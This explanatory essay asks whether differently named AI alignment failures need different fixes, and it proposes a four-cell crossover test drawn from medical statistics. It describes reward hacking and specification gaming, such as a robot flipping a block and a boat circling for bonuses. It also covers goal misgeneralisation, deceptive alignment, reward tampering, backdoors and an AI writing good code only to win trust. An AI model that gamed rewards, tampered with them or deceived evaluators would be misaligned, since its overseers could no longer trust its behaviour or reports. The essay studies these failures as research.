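# Do Differently Named AI Alignment Failures Need Different Fixes?

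## The three pairs of failures and the fixes they suggest

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as their designers and users intend. Researchers have named different kinds of alignment failure, and several of the names come in pairs: specification failures and proxy gaming, outer and inner misalignment, and robustness failures and monitoring failures. The pairing suggests that each kind needs its own fix. Some medical distinctions change the treatment in this way, such as the one between bacterial infections, which antibiotics cure, and viral infections, which they don't. Other distinctions describe an illness well without changing what a doctor prescribes. To see which sort the alignment terms might be, it helps to start with how a system acquires an objective.

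### How training gives a system an objective

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an objective, a formula that scores what the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps that improve the score, so nobody writes the behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, describes two main stages for today's general-purpose models. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data. Post-training then refines it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. The reward may come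 from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. Researchers call the trained system a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns situations into actions.

Training can go wrong at two points. First, designers can seldom score what they want, so they score a measurable proxy instead. For example, they may reward code that passes the tests when they want code that works, or answers that people rate highly when they want good answers. Bengio and colleagues call human approval a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, and they cite an experiment in which training on feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

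The other difficulty is that training covers only a sample of the situations the system will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this formally. Training selects a function by its score on a training set, but two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces then depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method, and on chance factors such as the random starting weights. The danger grows when the new situations differ systematically from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift.

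### Specification failures and proxy gaming

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

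The post blames the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which optimised the reward it was given, so the remedy is better reward design. For the Lego task, a fuller specification would also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one. For the boat, there is a mathematical safeguard. Bonuses that guide an agent towards a distant goal leave the best policy unchanged if they have the form F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after action a, φ is any function that gives each situation a value, and γ sets how much future reward counts. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on this guarantee to keep its bonuses from becoming a second source of error. When γ is 1, bonuses of this form add up to zero around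 any closed loop, so an agent gains nothing by circling, unlike the boat, whose bonuses did not cancel out.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) treat "proxy gaming" as a problem of brittle proxies, separate from the difficulty of specifying objectives. They retell the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the proxy in such cases as one that "initially seems to correlate with the ideal goal". In the typical curve that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) draws, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. This does not always happen. The same paper cites experiments by Pan and colleagues with hand-built proxies, in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

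*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the idea more exact by adding a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, but the two may diverge without limit in situations the policy rarely or never reaches. A system is hacking the reward if it pursues the proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy would.

Many authors use "specification gaming" and "proxy gaming" as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, but then lists it and "proxy optimization" as two separate categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead distinguishes exploits that a model learns during training from exploits of a badly stated task once the model is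 in use. Krakovna and colleagues remark that a strong algorithm can turn a slight misspecification into a strange solution that a weaker one would never find, which is close to proxy gaming, though they don't use that term.

Comparing fixes requires stricter definitions. From here on, a specification failure means that the stated objective is wrong from the start, so that pursuing it even moderately gives bad results. Proxy gaming means that a proxy tracks the real goal in ordinary conditions but stops doing so under hard optimisation. "Specification gaming" refers only to the behaviour, which either fault can cause. "Reward hacking" is specification gaming directed at a training reward or a grader, such as passing tests without solving the problem.

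The suggested fixes follow almost directly from these definitions. If the objective is wrong from the start, stopping training early only gives a milder version of the wrong behaviour, so somebody has to rewrite the objective. If the proxy is good up to a point, it should be enough to stop near that point or otherwise limit how hard the system optimises. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that one such limit, reducing exploration during training, can keep a system from discovering reward hacks but also leaves it fewer chances to find creative solutions the designers would have welcomed.

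### Outer and inner misalignment

The terms "outer" and "inner" alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which raised the concern that a trained network might itself search for outcomes that score well by some standard of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the objective used in training, called the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that gave good scores. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

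Their toy example is a maze in which every door during training is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, that reward is indistinguishable from one that gives 1 for reaching anything red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may head for the doors or for the red objects. The example also shows why anyone would expect inner misalignment to need its own fix. The reward was already correct and needed no repair, but the training mazes had no blue doors.

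Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption that the network contains a search process and studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new situations. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count this as a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was no longer acting competently.

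The same paper connects the vocabularies through three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they actually build in, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment or specification gaming, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment or goal misgeneralisation. Researchers dispute where the boundary lies, but roughly, outer misalignment means that the training objective itself rewards behaviour the designers do not want, and inner misalignment means that the trained system pursues something other than the training objective. On this reading, specification failures and proxy gaming are both forms of outer misalignment, so the pairs overlap and do not describe six separate failures.

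The names suggest changing the reward in one case and what the system learns in the other. Reward-side fixes repair the grader, add a penalty or close a loophole, while generalisation-side fixes keep the reward and change the training data or prompts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) sorts research in a similar way. It lists learning from human feedback and scalable oversight (methods for supervising tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided) under misspecified rewards, and puts under goal misgeneralisation both training on inputs built to provoke misbehaviour and tools for inspecting the concepts a network has learned. Shah and colleagues recommend first making sure the scoring function is good, then widening the range of training situations. They admit that the second step is hard because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before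 the system goes into use.

### Robustness and monitoring failures

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers four problem areas, including robustness (withstanding hazards) and monitoring (identifying hazards). A robustness failure occurs when a system behaves badly under unusual or hostile inputs. An unusual input might be a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, and a hostile one might be malware altered to evade a detector. A monitoring failure occurs when bad behaviour or a dangerous input goes unnoticed. The paper's examples include a face-recognition system with a hidden backdoor. The system guards a building normally until someone wears a particular item of jewellery, and then lets that person in.

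One failure calls for training the system on rare, simulated and adversarial inputs to make it more robust. The other calls for better detection, such as an anomaly detector that triggers a fail-safe and alerts a person.

This pair differs from the others because robustness and monitoring failures can both be present in the same incident, whereas outer and inner misalignment are rival explanations of a bad result, at least in simple cases. Suppose a car brakes for a stop sign on a shirt and reports complete confidence, so the driver does not take over. The misreading is a robustness failure and the unwarranted confidence is a monitoring failure, and fixing either one might have prevented the harm. Bengio and colleagues likewise separate safeguards that developers build into a model from those that monitor it in use, and they suggest that preventing some harms may take several layers at once.

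The fixes for one pair also apply to failures in other pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues call progress in robustness and monitoring key to mitigating proxy gaming, because a learned reward is itself a neural network, and a system trained to maximise it has the same incentive to find its errors as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues class goal misgeneralisation as a kind of robustness failure and also advise monitoring for it.

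| Pair | Failure | What goes wrong | Fix the name suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and proxies | Specification failure | The objective is wrong from the start | Rewrite the objective |
| | Proxy gaming | A useful proxy breaks down under hard optimisation | Limit optimisation |
| Outer and inner | Outer misalignment | The training objective rewards unwanted behaviour | Change the reward |
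| | Inner misalignment | The system pursues something other than the training objective | Change what the system learns |
| Robustness and monitoring | Robustness failure | The system behaves badly under unusual or hostile inputs | Harden the system |
| | Monitoring failure | A fault or a dangerous input goes unnoticed | Improve detection |

### The names in current use

All of these terms are still in use. Bengio and colleagues explain misalignment by "goal misspecification", where the given goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation", which they illustrate with an agent that learned to go to where a coin usually was. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how large companies respond to AI risks, lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as ways misaligned behaviour enters a system during design and development.

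Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI systems that act on their own. Citing Hubinger's distinction between outer and inner alignment, they put specification gaming and reward hacking in one risk category and deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well under evaluation while pursuing other aims, in another. They also ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks, covering three risk categories, and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10. This is some reason to measure the risks separately, but it isn't evidence about whether they need different fixes, since the same fix could work for two failures whose scores are unrelated.

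Some authors infer that different kinds of failure need different fixes. Shah and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, group risks by the factors "that drive differences in mitigation approaches", such as whether the user or the AI is the adversary. But they put specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in the same group, misalignment, and advise combining fixes for cases that mix groups. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that mitigations for specification gaming in language models usually involve fixing the training data, including the human feedback. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) goes furthest. It proposes a new failure, in which training compresses different reasons for disapproval into one signal, and argues that because this differs from specification gaming, it may need structural changes rather than the refined objective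 that specification gaming needs. This argument depends on the proposed failure turning out to exist.

These arguments rest mostly on definitions, and a fix may seem to follow inevitably from a definition yet do little in practice. Do the suggested fixes work when somebody tries them?

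## What result would show that two failures need different fixes

To show that two failures need different fixes, somebody has to try both fixes on both failures. Suppose one team rewrites the objective in a case of specification failure, another limits optimisation in a case of proxy gaming, and the bad behaviour stops in both cases. Each team's fix was the one the failure's name suggested, but rewriting the objective might have worked for both failures.

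### The four-cell test

Suppose we apply two fixes, 1 and 2, separately to each of two failures, A and B, and measure the percentage of cases in which the bad behaviour still occurs. A1 and A2 are the percentages for failure A after fixes 1 and 2, and B1 and B2 are the corresponding percentages for failure B. It also helps to know how often each failure occurs with no fix, since one fix can work better than the other and still be useless.

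The difference A1 − A2 compares the two fixes on failure A, and B1 − B2 compares them on failure B. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

Interaction = (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2)

Statisticians use the word "interaction" when the effect of one thing depends on another. Here it measures how much the advantage of one fix over the other depends on the failure. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) calculates an interaction for lung cancer, using data in which the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. Asbestos added 0.56 percentage points to the risk of non-smokers and 3.55 points to the risk of smokers, so the interaction was the difference, 2.99 points.

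Testing two fixes on two failures, A and B, can produce three results. The same fix may win on both failures by a similar margin, it may win on both by clearly different margins, or one fix may be best for A and the other for B, which is a crossover. The figures in this table are invented.

| Result | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar margins | 10% | 40% | 15% | 50% | 5 points |
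| Different margins | 10% | 40% | 45% | 50% | −25 points |
| Crossover | 10% | 40% | 60% | 15% | −75 points |

In the crossover, the sum is (10 − 40) − (60 − 15) = −75. Fix 1 does 30 points better than fix 2 on failure A and 45 points worse on failure B. When fix 1 does better on both failures by similar margins, the sum is (10 − 40) − (15 − 50) = 5.

In the row with different margins, the interaction of 25 points shows that fix 1 has a much smaller advantage on B, but a developer choosing between these two fixes would still pick fix 1 for both failures. Readers are most likely to mistake this row for evidence that the failures need different fixes. The statisticians Gail and Simon made the same distinction for clinical trials in a 1985 paper in *Biometrics*. They used "qualitative or crossover interactions" for cases where one treatment is superior for some patients and the alternative is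 superior for others, and they judged that differences in size alone usually matter less in the clinic.

Another reason to look for a crossover, rather than just any interaction, is that the size and even the direction of an interaction can depend on the units. In the row with similar margins, fix 1's lead in percentage points is bigger on failure B, 35 points against 30. Its lead as a ratio is bigger on failure A, where fix 2 leaves four times as much failure as fix 1, compared with 3.3 times on B. The direction also depends on the units in the lung cancer figures. Together, smoking and asbestos add more risk than the sum of their separate effects, but they multiply the risk by less than the product of their separate ratios. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on some scale, so just finding one is not very interesting. A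 crossover remains under any such change of units, because rescaling keeps 10 below 40 and 60 above 15.

### What a diagnosis is worth

A developer who can't tell failure A from failure B has to use the same fix for both. If the two failures are equally common and the crossover figures apply, fix 1 leaves an average of 35% of the failure and fix 2 leaves 27.5%, so fix 2 is the best single choice. A developer who learns which failure it is before choosing a fix leaves 10% in one case and 15% in the other, an average of 12.5%. The value of the diagnosis is the expected improvement over the best single fix, which here is 15 percentage points.

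When fix 1 wins by similar margins on both failures, the value of the diagnosis is zero, because the developer uses fix 1 with or without it and ends up at 12.5% either way. The value is also zero when fix 1 wins by different margins, even though the interaction is 25 points.

The value of a diagnosis depends on how common each kind of failure is. Let p be the share of cases that are A. In the crossover, using fix 2 on every case loses 30 points on each A case, an average loss of 30p. Using fix 1 on every case loses 45 points on each B case, an average loss of 45(1 − p). A developer without a diagnosis will choose the fix with the smaller average loss, so that loss is what a diagnosis would save. The saving is largest, at 18 points, when 60% of cases are A. If only 5% of cases are A, it is 1.5 points, and the distinction hardly matters in practice even though the crossover is as large as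 before.

A diagnosis can also be wrong. Choosing the wrong fix raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points on A cases and 45 on B cases, or 37.5 on average when the two kinds are equally common. If the developer mislabels 20% of each kind, the average failure rate rises from 12.5% to 20%, and the diagnosis loses half its value. At 40% it has no value, and above 40% the developer would do better to ignore the labels and use fix 2 for everything.

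Health economists calculate a similar quantity, the expected value of individualised care, which is the benefit that doctors give up when they choose treatments by the population average. *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) estimates that matching treatment to each patient's preferences would be worth about $70 million a year for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States. Finding the treatment that was most cost-effective on average was worth only $0.7 million. In the paper's model, the gain from individualised care almost vanished when insurance led the people choosing treatments to ignore their costs.

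A distinction also has to be knowable before the fix is chosen. In *The role of the expected value of individualized care in cost-effectiveness analyses*, Van Gestel, Grutters and colleagues (2012) estimated that individualizing glaucoma care had a total value of €580 per patient. Most of that value came from facts nobody could yet observe, and very little from attributes doctors knew when they chose a treatment. The researchers calculated that a test predicting how fast the disease would progress could be worthwhile if it cost less than €130 per patient. They also note that this measure of value is most informative when it is close to zero, because then there is no reason to look for a better test. Likewise, the kind of alignment failure can't guide the choice of fix if it only becomes clear after a month of investigation or after one of the fixes has worked.

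A developer could also apply both fixes at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the combination leaves 12% of either failure in the crossover example. Without a diagnosis, the best policy is now to use both fixes. With a diagnosis, the developer would use fix 1 alone on failure A, leaving 10%, and both fixes on failure B, leaving 12%, for an average of 11%. The value of the diagnosis drops from 15 percentage points to 1. Whether that happens in practice depends on whether the fixes interfere with each other and on the drawbacks of adding the second one.

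### Distinctions that leave the fix unchanged

A distinction that has zero value for choosing among the available fixes may still be true, or useful for other purposes. Psychiatrists have argued about this for decades, because many of their diagnoses rest on clusters of symptoms with unknown causes. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) proposed judging validity and utility separately. A diagnosis based on symptoms is valid, in their sense, if a natural boundary separates the disorder from its neighbours, so that few patients fall in between. It has utility if it provides nontrivial information about the likely course of the illness or the results of treatment, or testable claims about what accompanies it. They concluded that most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid but that many were extremely useful.

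Validity on this account is all or nothing, while utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the concept. Kendell and Jablensky observe that schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept for a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. The four-cell test measures one part of utility and does not establish validity. Two alignment failures could have separate causes and still respond best to the same fix, if that fix addresses both. A label can also be useful for choosing treatment without marking a natural boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, and doctors set the threshold for hypertension on pragmatic grounds, but the label still affects what they prescribe.

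Cancer researchers have separate words for markers with these different uses. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* explains that a predictive marker is associated with benefit from one therapy relative to another. A prognostic marker indicates how the disease is likely to develop, which it can do even if every patient should get the same drug.

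The terms for alignment failures might be prognostic in this sense. If rewriting the objective were the best fix for both specification failures and proxy gaming, the distinction would still help predict whether trouble starts early in training or only under hard optimisation. It would also help with detection, because a reviewer might find a specification failure by reading the objective but would have to keep comparing the proxy with a better measure during training to find proxy gaming. And it would explain why one system failed its first checks while another passed them and went wrong later.

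### How often crossovers turn up in medicine

Gail and Simon illustrated their test with a trial of two breast cancer therapies, one with tamoxifen and one without. Among patients under 50 whose tumours had low levels of progesterone receptors, more were free of disease after three years on the therapy without tamoxifen. In every other group, the therapy with tamoxifen did better. VanderWeele and Knol, discussing this example, note that such a result matters even when the drug supply is unlimited. If a treatment helps everyone to different degrees, a hospital that can afford it may as well treat everyone. But in a crossover, where different groups do better on different treatments, giving everyone the same treatment leaves some patients with the worse one.

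Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues wrote in *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* that a treatment's effects are much more likely to differ between subgroups in size than in direction. They said doctors should generally disbelieve apparent reversals because they "have usually not been replicated consistently".

It is unclear how far this scepticism should carry over to AI. The subgroups in a clinical trial usually have the same disease and differ in age, sex or some blood test, so it would be surprising if a drug that helped one group harmed the other. Two alignment failures with different causes are more like two diseases, such as a bacterial and a viral infection. Whether the named failures are that different is still in dispute, so the comparison with clinical trials can't settle how likely a crossover is, but it does give a reason to want a second experiment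 before believing the first.

A closer parallel comes from education, where many teachers have believed that some pupils learn best from pictures and others from words, and that lessons should match. This belief implies a crossover, with visual learners doing better on pictures and verbal learners doing better on words. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) treated this crossover as the key test of the theory and reported that the core evidence for it was missing. They noted that many versions of the theory "have simply not been tested at all", so they did not conclude that it was false in every form. Likewise, an alignment distinction that has never been through a four-cell test lacks the key evidence for it but has not been shown to be false.

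### Why interactions are hard to measure

Training is partly random, so two runs with the same settings can produce models that behave differently. A measured failure rate is therefore an estimate, and an interaction is calculated from four such estimates.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out the arithmetic for a simple experiment with equal groups. Applied here, it starts from N training runs, a quarter of them in each cell, with results that vary from run to run by a standard deviation σ. The average effect of choosing fix 1 over fix 2 compares the half of the runs that used fix 1 with the half that used fix 2. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

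√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction uses four averages, each from only a quarter of the runs, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so halving one takes four times the data. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times as many runs for the same precision relative to its size. One that is half as large needs sixteen times as many, which is where Gelman gets the number in the title. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated clinical trials and found that the factor reaches 100 or more for interactions smaller than a fifth of the overall effect.

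An ordinary experiment will miss many real interactions. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes and colleagues, 2004) reports that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. For an interaction half that size, Gelman puts the chance at 10%. The few such interactions that reach statistical significance are overestimated by a factor of more than three on average.

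Crossovers are less affected by this problem than other interactions. With equal cells, a crossover exists exactly when the interaction is more than twice the average effect, ignoring signs. In the invented crossover, the interaction is 75 points and the average effect is only 7.5, because the two large differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Detecting an interaction twice as large as the average effect takes no more data than detecting the average effect itself. Researchers need much more data when the same fix does better on both failures and they want to know whether the margins differ, but that question matters less for choosing a fix.

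Detecting an interaction is not enough to establish a crossover, as the row with different margins shows. Researchers also have to know the direction of the difference on each failure separately. VanderWeele and Knol describe a simple check that uses a 90% confidence interval for A1 − A2 and another for B1 − B2. If one interval lies entirely below zero and the other entirely above it, the crossover is significant at the 5% level. The intervals can be 90% instead of the usual 95% because a false alarm requires them to fall on opposite sides of zero. A false alarm is most likely when the fixes differ greatly on one failure and not at all on the other, and even then the 90% interval for the zero difference has only a 5% chance of falling entirely on the side that would suggest a crossover.

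Suppose failure rates in the invented crossover vary from run to run with a known standard deviation of 20 points. With two runs in each cell, the interval for failure A goes from −63 to +3, so the data are compatible with a slight advantage for fix 2. With four runs in each cell, or sixteen in all, the interval for failure A goes from −53 to −7 and the interval for failure B goes from 22 to 68, which would be enough to establish this very large crossover. In practice, researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, which widens the intervals. Real differences between fixes may also be much smaller than 30 or 45 points.

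Researchers often skip the direct comparison. They find that a fix significantly reduces failure A but has no significant effect on failure B, and conclude that the fix is specific to A. The blog Data Colada lists this among the likely reasons why so many studies report interactions despite having too little data. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues where the subgroups did not differ, testing each subgroup separately produced a false difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether there was an overall effect. A formal test of the interaction did so in 5% of cases, as expected. Most of the false differences were a significant effect in one subgroup and no significant effect in the other.

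### How the test goes wrong

A test can't show that two failures need different fixes if researchers label each failure according to which fix worked. If they call a failure "inner misalignment" whenever more varied training data improves the agent, then "inner misalignment responds to new data" is true by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) uses the medical term *ex juvantibus* reasoning for this error of inferring a disorder's cause from the treatment that works. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that a lack of aspirin didn't cause.

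The circularity can be less obvious. Kendell and Jablensky note that one standard definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes especially well, largely because it already requires the illness to have lasted some time. They also warn that once a diagnosis comes into general use, people start to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms. "The agent went for the red objects because it was inwardly misaligned" has the same weakness if the label only redescribes what the agent did. Researchers can avoid this by classifying each case before trying the fixes, using evidence other than how the case responds to them.

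Unequal effort can produce a crossover even if the two failures don't need different fixes. A team that expects fix 1 to suit failure A and fix 2 to suit failure B might try twenty settings of each fix on the failure they expect it to fix, but only the default settings on the other. Each fix may then beat the other on that failure simply because the team tuned it there. For a fair comparison, both fixes need similar amounts of computing power, data and attempts on both failures, and the final measurements should come from runs not used for tuning.

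A subtler problem arises when the two failures are measured differently. Researchers might record failure A as the percentage of tasks on which a model cheats and failure B as the reward that an agent loses in a maze. Subtracting or averaging these numbers is meaningless, so neither the interaction nor the value of the diagnosis can be meaningfully calculated. Researchers can still test for a crossover, which requires only that both fixes be measured in the same way on each failure. But the measure must also count the harm that a fix does. Otherwise, a fix that makes a model refuse every request would score best on both failures, because it would reduce almost any misbehaviour to zero.

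Claims about a fix depend on the number of training runs, which is easy to overstate. Testing one trained model on 10,000 prompts gives a precise failure rate for that model, but little evidence of what the same fix would do in another run. With only one run in each cell, an experiment can't separate the effect of the fix from luck. The number of cases matters in the same way. One maze and one coding task provide only one example of each kind of failure, however often they are repeated.

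The maze and the coding task also differ in many ways besides the kind of failure. If the failure in the maze is inner misalignment and the failure in the coding task is outer misalignment, a crossover between them might come from the size of the model or the type of task. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a drug whose effect varies with hair colour because hair colour is correlated with a gene. Hair colour could then help doctors decide who should take the drug, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect. Similarly, finding a crossover between two badly matched cases could help a developer who meets exactly those cases again, but it would give no reason to think that the distinction between inner and outer misalignment contributed to it.

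## Deciding which kind of failure a case is

To run the four-cell test, researchers have to label each case before they try a fix. Sometimes this is easy. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

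The same paper gives a simple way to label such a case, by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the original reward. A high score means the reward was misspecified, and a low score means the agent is pursuing some other goal. The boat that went in circles hitting green blocks scored highly, so its failure was outer. The CoinRun agents missed the coin and scored poorly, so theirs was inner. The check works because the reward in both games is defined by a computer program that can score any situation.

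Both labels also apply only if the agent is competently pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues tested for this in a small grid world by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were aiming at some goal with how likely it would be under a rule with no goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that kept heading for the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge competence by eye.

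### Ngo's three framings

Most AI systems are harder to label than game-playing agents. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers what he calls three and a half definitions of the distinction.

Framing 1 is close to the check on the original reward. It applies to a policy that scores well in training and then acts in a new environment without further training. The policy may behave incompetently, competently and well, or competently and badly. In the last case, the failure is outer if the original reward function scores the behaviour highly and inner if it scores it low. Ngo points out that the distinction blurs when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

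Framing 1.5 classifies failures by their main cause instead. The policy's behaviour in the new environment depends on the rewards it received in training and on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that affect how it generalises. A failure is outer if incorrect rewards were the main cause, and inner if inductive biases were. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer.

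Framing 2 concerns what the policy is trying to achieve. Ngo defines goals as representations inside the network that correlate strongly with its estimates of the value of different outcomes. A bad goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented it. Applying this definition requires finding the goals inside the network, and Ngo noted that nobody knew whether the language model GPT-3 estimated the value of conversational outcomes at all.

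Framing 3 covers systems that keep learning while in use. If feedback can quickly change such a system's goals, a bad outcome is mainly due to the feedback, and Ngo calls it an online outer failure. If feedback can't easily change the goals, earlier training explains the outcome. He treats the cases as a spectrum, with no fixed boundary between 10 training steps and 100,000.

Only Framing 1 labels a failure without reference to what would have prevented it. The other framings partly define an outer failure as one that better rewards would have fixed, which brings back the problem of labelling failures by which fix works. Their labels can also change when somebody invents a new fix. Ngo notes that if developers learn to reward a network's internal activity as well as its actions, more failures will count as outer. He considers this an advantage, since turning inner failures into more legible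 outer ones is a step towards fixing them. But it is a drawback for the four-cell test, which requires labels that don't depend on which fixes exist.

Some failures fit neither label. An agent that hacks the hardware that calculates its reward gets a high reward that an untampered copy of the reward function would not have given. Ngo puts this in a third category, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The paper also notes that one system can have both an imperfectly specified goal and a generalisation failure.

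### Two rewards that agree in training

*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation with two reward functions, the true one, R, and another, R′. The agent acts as if it were maximising R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, but an agent maximising R would act this way only in training. The definition assumes that the value of R is known everywhere, but when the reward comes from people's judgements, its value is known only where somebody has made a judgement.

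Suppose R₁ and R₂ are two ways of filling in the missing values. They agree on every training situation s and every action a,

R₁(s, a) = R₂(s, a)

but disagree about an unwanted action a\* in a new situation s\*:

R₁(s\*, a\*) = 1 and R₂(s\*, a\*) = 0

Training uses only the reward values in the training situations, where R₁ and R₂ agree, so with the same random seed it produces the same policy for either function. Suppose that policy takes the action a\* in s\*. This action scores highly under R₁ and poorly under R₂, so the failure is outer if R₁ is the designers' reward and inner if R₂ is. The weights, training record and behaviour are identical in both cases, so examining them can't show which label is right.

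Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training rewards fit "reach a line" and "reach something yellow" equally well, so the label depends on what the designers wanted and on how they would have written the reward:

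| Designers want | Reward checks for | Score for the gem | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Shape | Low | Inner misalignment |
| Lines | Colour | High | Outer misalignment |
| Yellow things | Colour | High | No failure |

The label in the second row is a poor guide to the fix. "Outer misalignment" suggests changing the reward, but replacing the colour check with a shape check would change nothing by itself, because every line in the training mazes was yellow and there were no gems. The designers would also have to add mazes in which the two checks give different results. Rohin Shah (2023) makes the general point in *Pop quiz* that correcting feedback only on inputs that never came up in training leaves the trained system unchanged.

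One definition he discusses depends only on the feedback the system actually received. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the system still behaved badly later. In the maze, this makes the failure inner whichever check the designers wrote, so the label now matches the fix that could work. This definition also relies on a record that exists before anyone tries a fix, which makes it the most suitable of these definitions for a four-cell test.

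The definition still leaves room for disagreement about what counts as good feedback. Suppose an AI produces useful code during training only to win its developers' trust. Rewarding that code is good feedback if only the output matters, but bad if the system's reasons matter too. Rohin Shah also points out that most real failures will be complicated mixtures, and that the definition doesn't settle how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. He dislikes all the definitions he considers, including this one, and generally advises against sorting failures into outer and inner, though he accepts that a few cases, such as CoinRun, are clear.

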